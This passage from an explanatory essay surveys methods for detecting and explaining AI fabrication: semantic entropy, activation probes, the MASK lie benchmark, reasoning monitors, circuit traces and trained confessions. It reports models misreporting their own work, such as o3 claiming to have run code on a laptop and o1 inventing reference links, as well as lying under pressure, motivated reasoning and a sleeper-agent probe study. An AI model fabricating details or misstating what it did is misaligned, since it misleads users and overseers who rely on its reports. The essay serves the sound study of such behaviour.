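If the model invents the same 34% every time, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a true figure. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the research: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The method targets confabulation, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude learned misconceptions and cases in which a model lies to earn a reward. If training on approval taught a model to repeat one persuasive fabrication, semantic entropy would miss it.

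Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 further answers meant the same as the original wrong one. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, about chance or worse, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of one small model's hallucinations on a question set were identical in all ten runs. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. If that pattern continues, comparing repeated answers will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

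Different models often make different mistakes, so a second model can help detect them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But models that draw on the same false source could still repeat the same fabricated claim.

### Reading internal activations

As a language model processes text, it represents each token with a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, while the model is writing them.

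The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An entity's score is the highest probability for any of its tokens, because sometimes only one token is wrong, as the last two digits may be in "born in 2002".

To train the probes, Obeso and colleagues needed thousands of answers with the invented entities marked. They had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They counted entities with either of the last two labels as invented, so the probes partly learned to detect details that a search couldn't confirm.

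The probes were tested on long factual answers, medical advice (HealthBench), trivia and mathematics. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The adapted probe also adds a small set of trainable weights to the model itself.

| Test | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Linear probe (AUROC) | Adapted probe (AUROC) | Share caught by adapted probe at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
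| Medical advice | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes add almost no computing time and need no search. They worked nearly as well on text from other models, so someone without access to a closed model's activations could run its answer through an open model and probe that model's activations instead. But the probes were generally less accurate when the text came from a model larger than the one being probed, possibly because the smaller model lacked the knowledge to recognize correct details.

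Part of the measured error comes from mistakes in the labels. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of 50 sampled entities. When the researchers planted 904 known errors in passages from Wikipedia, Claude's search process found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

A more basic weakness is that the probes look for invented entities, so they can miss false connections between real things. When ChatGPT attributed Yulia Svyrydenko's words to Volodymyr Zelensky, both people and the words were real, so there was no invented entity to find. Probes are also worse at detecting errors that a model repeats across answers, although semantic entropy has more trouble with these. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained on the same kind of questions had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on such self-consistent errors, against 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied.

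Later results differ on how useful probes are. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an AUROC of 0.952 for a simple probe on models with about seven billion parameters. But they used controlled pairs of examples, so the figure may not apply to long answers that mix true and false details. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the model's confidence in its output was a better signal than a probe in every model tested above 410 million parameters, though none had more than seven billion. A probe could still give a warning before the model writes anything.

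Researchers have also used probes that detect invented entities to supply training rewards (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). But detecting an invented name does not show whether the model intended to mislead.

### How many alarms are real

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common fabrication is. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims and 5% are fabricated. A detector that catches 80% of fabricated claims and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 40 of the 50 fabricated claims and 95 of the 950 others, so only 40 of the 135 flagged claims (about 30%) are fabricated.

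This detector is slightly better than Obeso and colleagues' adapted probe on long factual answers. The table shows how its results would change with the rate of fabrication.

| Fabricated claims per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 99 | 6% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 300 | 240 | 60 | 70 | 77% |

The first and last rows roughly match GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rates on everyday prompts (0.8%) and on *HalluHard* (about 30%), although the measures differ. The same detector could therefore be useful for difficult legal research and mostly a nuisance in everyday chat. Sakai and colleagues ran into this problem when most of the conference papers their software flagged were false alarms.

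False alarms also distort estimates of how often a model fabricates. In the 5% example, the detector flags 13.5% of claims, nearly three times the true rate. Researchers who know its error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share caught − false alarm rate)

Here, (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) gives 0.05. The correction works only if the detector performs as well on the new answers as it did in testing, which is doubtful if the new answers contain more obscure names.

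A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more fabrications. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping the model whenever a probe's score rose too high. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, they had to lose about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for ordinary use.

A fast detector could instead select which claims to check with a search. In the 5% example, it would send 135 claims to the slower checker instead of 1,000. If that checker had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would correctly flag 32 of the 40 fabricated claims and wrongly flag about 10 of the 95 true ones, so about 77% of the claims it flagged would be fabricated. In practice, the improvement would probably be smaller, because the detector and the checker are both likely to flag true but obscure details.

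## Whether the model knows it is inventing

A probe may flag Dr Helena Marwick as an invented name, but it doesn't show whether the assistant had information indicating that she doesn't exist. Naming her was confabulation if the assistant had no such information, and strategic fabrication if it did but named her anyway to win approval. "Knowing" here means only that the model holds information that researchers can bring out in some other way, such as by asking a different question, and doesn't imply awareness.

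### Four tests and a third possibility

Suppose the assistant in the bus example has the council's report. Researchers could try four tests to find out why it wrote "34%".

| Test | Result that suggests strategic fabrication | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally whether the report gives a figure | The model answers no | A model can fail to use information it has, without any motive |
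| Change what an invented figure earns, for example by announcing a check | The figure disappears | The announcement may simply prompt the model to reread the report |
| Read the reasoning it wrote before answering | The reasoning mentions making up a figure | The reasoning may leave out or misstate what produced the answer |
| Examine its internal state | The state marks the figure as false or unknown | The mark may have no effect on the answer, or researchers may look for it in the wrong place |

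The shopping assistant that Liang and colleagues trained comes close to meeting two of these conditions. Training that rewarded immediate satisfaction made it much more likely to claim that a product had features its table listed as absent. But it may have learned to ignore the table rather than to read and contradict it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this third possibility in *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true. A model indifferent in this sense would write whatever figure suits the reply, even if it had information that could have corrected the figure.

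Liang and colleagues built a measure on Frankfurt's idea. They take the correlation r between how likely the model rates a claim when asked directly and whether it goes on to assert the claim, and calculate

index = 1 − |r|

An honest model has an r near 1 and a consistent liar has an r near −1, so both score close to 0 on the index. A model whose assertions are unrelated to its own ratings scores close to 1. The index rose from about 0.38 to 0.67 after RLHF, which fits growing indifference to the truth better than systematic lying. Because the index is an average, it can't show whether a single invented figure was a lie or a product of indifference.

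### Statements compared with beliefs

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, combined the first two tests on 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and goes through three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, such as a request to draft a press statement.
2. The model answers neutral questions about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions.
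3. A language model extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares them.

If the neutral answers agree with one another, they count as the model's belief, even if they are wrong. A statement the model makes under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts this belief. If the neutral answers conflict or the model doesn't know, it is labeled as having "no belief", and its statement under pressure can't count as a lie.

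| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded, refused or had no belief | Lied at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 35.8% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones. The smallest model in the table lied least, partly because it had fewer beliefs to contradict. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs but lied more often. The correlation between computing power and lying weakened when Ren and colleagues left out examples where the model had no belief, and it vanished when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten tries.

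One of MASK's six kinds of prompt, "Fabricated Statistics", tests whether a model invents or manipulates numbers. Ren and colleagues found that no kind of prompt accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies. But MASK counts a statement as a lie only if it contradicts something the model believes, and an invented statistic usually fills a gap in what the model knows. For example, MASK wouldn't count it as a lie if a model replied "I have no figure" to every neutral question and then wrote "34%" in a press statement, even though the model would have invented a detail it represents as unknown.

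The benchmark also assumes intent instead of measuring it. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, and some of their prompts are direct requests for misinformation. A model that complies makes a statement it would deny elsewhere, but it may be following an instruction rather than pursuing its own goal. The automatic verdicts matched human labels 86.4% of the time in a check of 150 examples.

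A model can contradict its own correct answers even without pressure. Simhi and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied questions that a model could consistently answer correctly. Seemingly trivial changes to the prompt led it to give a wrong answer, sometimes with high certainty, even though it had no incentive to do so. To attribute a false answer to an incentive, researchers would therefore need a comparison prompt that is just as long and distracting but lacks the incentive.

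### What the reasoning text mentions

The steps that reasoning models write before answering occasionally mention that a detail is invented. In an example from OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1-preview, an early reasoning model without web access, a user who had been discussing brownie recipes asked for more references. The model's reasoning included the words "cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It then supplied twelve references that didn't exist, with links and descriptions, and didn't tell the user that it couldn't retrieve URLs.

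The model evidently had information showing that it couldn't look up real addresses, which rules out simple ignorance. But its reasoning doesn't identify any particular link as false. It treats plausible links as good enough, which is closer to bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense than to lying, since a liar would know the right address and give another.

To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-4o read the reasoning and answers for 102,443 artificial prompts. It flagged 811 responses (0.79%) as deceptive.

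| Kind of flagged response | Number | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| "Intentional" hallucination | 389 | 0.38% |
| Unintentional hallucination | 183 | 0.18% |
| Overconfident answer | 18 | 0.02% |
| Other, mostly harmless | 221 | 0.22% |

"Intentional" means that the reasoning contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was wrong. These cases mostly involved requests for articles, websites or books. In its reasoning for one of the overconfident answers, the model wrote that it should tell the user a word needed verifying, but its answer presented the word as correct. OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview deceived a user for any reason other than to satisfy the request.

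The 0.38% covers only responses the monitor flagged, so it does not estimate all strategic fabrication. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of test cases. Wrongly flagging 8% of the honest responses here would have produced about 8,000 flags instead of 811, so either it was far more accurate on ordinary responses than in testing, or its errors were mainly misses. It also could not detect an invention that the reasoning didn't mention, and OpenAI warned that the reasoning might not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

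A model can also invent an account of its own work. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about an OpenAI model that repeatedly claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it wrongly presented a number as prime, claimed to have tested it with a program, and blamed a copying error when the user objected.

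The laptop is a fabricated specific, and it made the numbers seem to come from a calculation. Transluce could see the conversations but not the model's hidden reasoning. It suggested several possible causes, including training that rewards correct final answers and the removal of earlier reasoning from the conversation. A model without access to its earlier reasoning may guess when asked how it reached a number.

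OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports deceptive responses in 2.1% of cases for GPT-5's reasoning version and 4.8% for o3, on conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. These rates can't be compared with the 0.38% from the o1 study, because the category covers more than invented details and the prompts differ. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. That test shows how a model responds without the evidence it needs, but not whether it detected that the image was missing.

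According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 gave some answers confidently even though it was unsure of them. Ignorance doesn't fully explain those answers either, at least if the model was unsure before it gave them. But a model can be unsure of an answer that turns out to be right.

### Tracing an invention inside the model

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how groups of internal signals, called *features*, in Claude 3.5 Haiku influence one another and the next word. To check a trace, the researchers suppress or strengthen a feature and see whether the answer changes as predicted.

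In one trace of how a model answers questions about people, features that lead to an answer such as "I don't know" are active by default. When the model recognizes a name, "known entity" features suppress them and let it answer. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan's sport but declines one about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

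The same mechanism can misfire by itself. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one he hadn't written. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model had no suitable title to give. In the bus example, familiarity with reports on bus fares could similarly switch off the refusal when the model has no figure to give.

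This is confabulation with an identifiable cause. The trace contains a signal that the name is familiar, but no step in which the model marks the paper as wrong and names it anyway. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) offer a related account in which a fast associative pathway overrides a slower contextual one. They report a correlation of −0.863 between the slower pathway's coherence and the rate of hallucination. Neither account requires the model to represent its answer as false.

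Another trace looks more like inventing a number to support a conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the value of 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model can't compute such a cosine unaided. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it got this number by working backwards from the user's answer (4 / 5 = 0.8). The cosine is actually about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.

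The model invented the 0.8 to support a wrong answer and presented it as a step toward that answer. Someone who checked it against the true cosine, rounded to one decimal place, would have confirmed it. Without the user's suggestion, the model stated a value, and the researchers found no sign of the calculation it claimed to have done. They call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, and they call working backward from the user's suggestion motivated reasoning.

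The two runs test the effect of an incentive and also show some of the mechanism. A suggested answer changed where the invented number came from. The trace shows only which signals produced the number, so it doesn't establish that the model represented 0.8 as false. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied a small model that Anthropic has long since replaced.

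### The probe that stopped working

If a model marks its own false statements in some consistent way, a probe might learn to read the mark. Researchers at Anthropic had seemed to succeed at this with a *sleeper agent*, a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Their method was simple:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "yes", then by the answer "no", and record its activations each time.
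2. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction.
3. Measure how far the activations for a new program point in that direction.

The result separated the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. Wen and colleagues tried the approach on their own model after RLHF, replacing the direction with a small neural network and searching over layers and training settings. Even their best result was not much better than random guessing.

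Wen and colleagues conclude that misleading behaviour that emerges in ordinary training can differ from behaviour that researchers implant, so a detector that works on implanted behaviour may fail on the kind that emerges. The warning is sound, but the result doesn't establish whether their model knew its programs were wrong.

The sleeper agent wrote bad code when a trigger was present, which gave the probe a clear difference to detect. The RLHF model had no such trigger. The probe's near-chance score on that model could mean that the model didn't register its mistakes, in which case even a perfect detector of known falsehoods would perform at chance, or that it registered them in a form this probe couldn't read.

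The probe test also concerned programs, so it provides no direct evidence about the invented quotations in the reading task. The shortened passages are more relevant to those quotations. A model given only the opening of a chapter can't determine whether a quotation appears later, but it may still have information that it is quoting text it wasn't given.

A successful probe wouldn't prove intent either. Obeso and colleagues' entity probes detect many invented names, so the activations carry information about invention. But a probe can detect information that the model never uses to generate text. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would have to change it and see whether the model stopped inventing, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for familiar names.

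### Confidence while inventing

Mason and Anand (2026) claim in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that models report the highest confidence exactly when they are fabricating. They give AUROC scores of 0.28 to 0.36, well below chance, for four open models with four to eight billion parameters.

The evidence for this claim is thin. Mason and Anand don't give the number of questions, the rating scale or the scoring rules for the confidence test. They describe in detail a different experiment, which uses 200 questions and measures entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next words. They also describe fabrications as having high entropy in one figure and lower entropy in another, which imply opposite things about the model's confidence.

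Larger models tested later in 2026 show the usual pattern of being right more often when they are more confident. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six of them find answers in a folder of financial documents and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When the relevant documents were mixed with irrelevant ones, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max was right in 93% of the 76 answers it rated 90 or above and in none of the ten it rated below 60. The ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol were less informative because it rated nearly all its answers 90 or above, and 81% of those were right. Sánchez counted wrong answers of every kind, not just inventions, so this isn't a direct replication, but the results make it unlikely that models are generally more confident when they are wrong.

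Even if a model reliably stated more confidence when it was wrong, that wouldn't show whether it was fabricating deliberately. A model that meant to deceive would express confidence, but so would one that had filled a gap in its knowledge without registering any doubt. The model generates its statement of confidence in the same way as the answer.

In Mason and Anand's tests, entropy was generally a fair guide to fabrication, with an AUROC of 0.757, but invented citations had lower entropy than real ones. They suggest that a model can produce a made-up citation with little uncertainty because the format is familiar, while recalling the details of a real one involves more uncertainty.

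### When a model admits it made something up

Sánchez also describes an admission by Claude Fable 5, the Anthropic model that was helping prepare the paper. On the night of 3 September 2026, the model presented accurate tables from the experiment alongside three unfounded claims. It misdescribed what one of the scripts did, said the paper didn't test questions requiring many linked look-ups, and analysed likely criticisms based on a study design it hadn't checked. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies, checked the documents and challenged the model.

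The model replied that the claims "weren't errors of memory" but "statements I invented to sound complete". It added, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine."

This apparent confession of strategic fabrication may not show that the model knew its claims were unfounded when it made them. It came 51 minutes after the first false claim and opens with "You're right", so the model was responding to an accusation. By then, the conversation contained Sánchez's objections, from which any reader could have concluded that the claims were unfounded. The model could have concluded the same, even if it lacked that information earlier. It may have composed its stated motive, "To sound complete", afterwards as a plausible explanation, much as o3 came up with a copying error.

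A model's admission that it invented something is good evidence that it knew at the time only if a model that knew is much more likely to admit it than one that didn't. Assistants often agree with users who challenge them, so a model that didn't know may also admit it. Sánchez could have tested this by also accusing the model of inventing the accurate tables. The transcript isn't public, and Sánchez presents the episode as a single observation that can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

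Ren and colleagues ran a better-controlled version with GPT-4o. After the model had answered under pressure, they asked a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. These included honest answers as well as lies, so it wasn't reporting a lie every time. This supports the claim that the model could recognize the contradiction afterwards. But it could have done so by comparing its earlier answer with what it would say now, so the match doesn't show that it drew on the correct answer while writing the false one.

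OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) introduced a way to train a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives results for a version of GPT-5 on five hallucination tests.

| | Admitted hallucinating | Didn't admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

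The remaining 4.7% of responses don't appear in this breakdown. The model confessed to a hallucination in 93% of the responses that contained one, but also in 21% of those that didn't. Because hallucinations were so common in these tests, 78% of the confessions were still true. If only 5% of responses contained a hallucination and the model confessed at the same rates, about 19% of its confessions would be true.

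A model can falsely admit to inventing something, so Fable 5's admission may not be reliable. Even if an admission is true, the model may have had doubts all along or only when it reviewed its answer.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

Confessions are useful for inventions that the model can recognize, but they do little about confabulation, because a model can't report an error it has no information about. Access to the source and credit for "I don't know", which worked in Shi, Zhao and Song's experiment, are more promising remedies for confabulation. Comparing repeated answers also helps if the inventions vary.

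If a model invents details because training rewards it, better access to sources won't be enough, since the model can ignore or contradict what it reads. Developers have to change what they reward, by checking more details before they rate an answer or by rewarding an honest report separately from the answer. Monitoring the reasoning text can catch cases like the brownie links, but if developers penalize the model for what it writes there, it may learn to keep inventing details without admitting it.

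Ren and colleagues tried two simpler remedies on Llama-2 models. A system prompt asking for honesty reduced the share of responses that were lies by 12.2 percentage points for the 7B model and 8.8 for the 13B model. Training that shifted the models' internal states towards those produced by honest prompts reduced it by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Many lies remained with either remedy. Asking for honesty can also do little when the model has no belief to report.

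To make an indifferent model consult the information it already has, a developer could require it to attach a passage from the source to each claim, and reject any claim the passage doesn't support. Sánchez calls such a link a *receipt* if another person can open the source and verify it, unlike a citation that the model merely asserts. In the bus example, the assistant would have to attach a passage to "34%", but the council's report contains no passage that supports the figure. The claim would be rejected whether the assistant knew the figure was false, didn't know, or never consulted the report.
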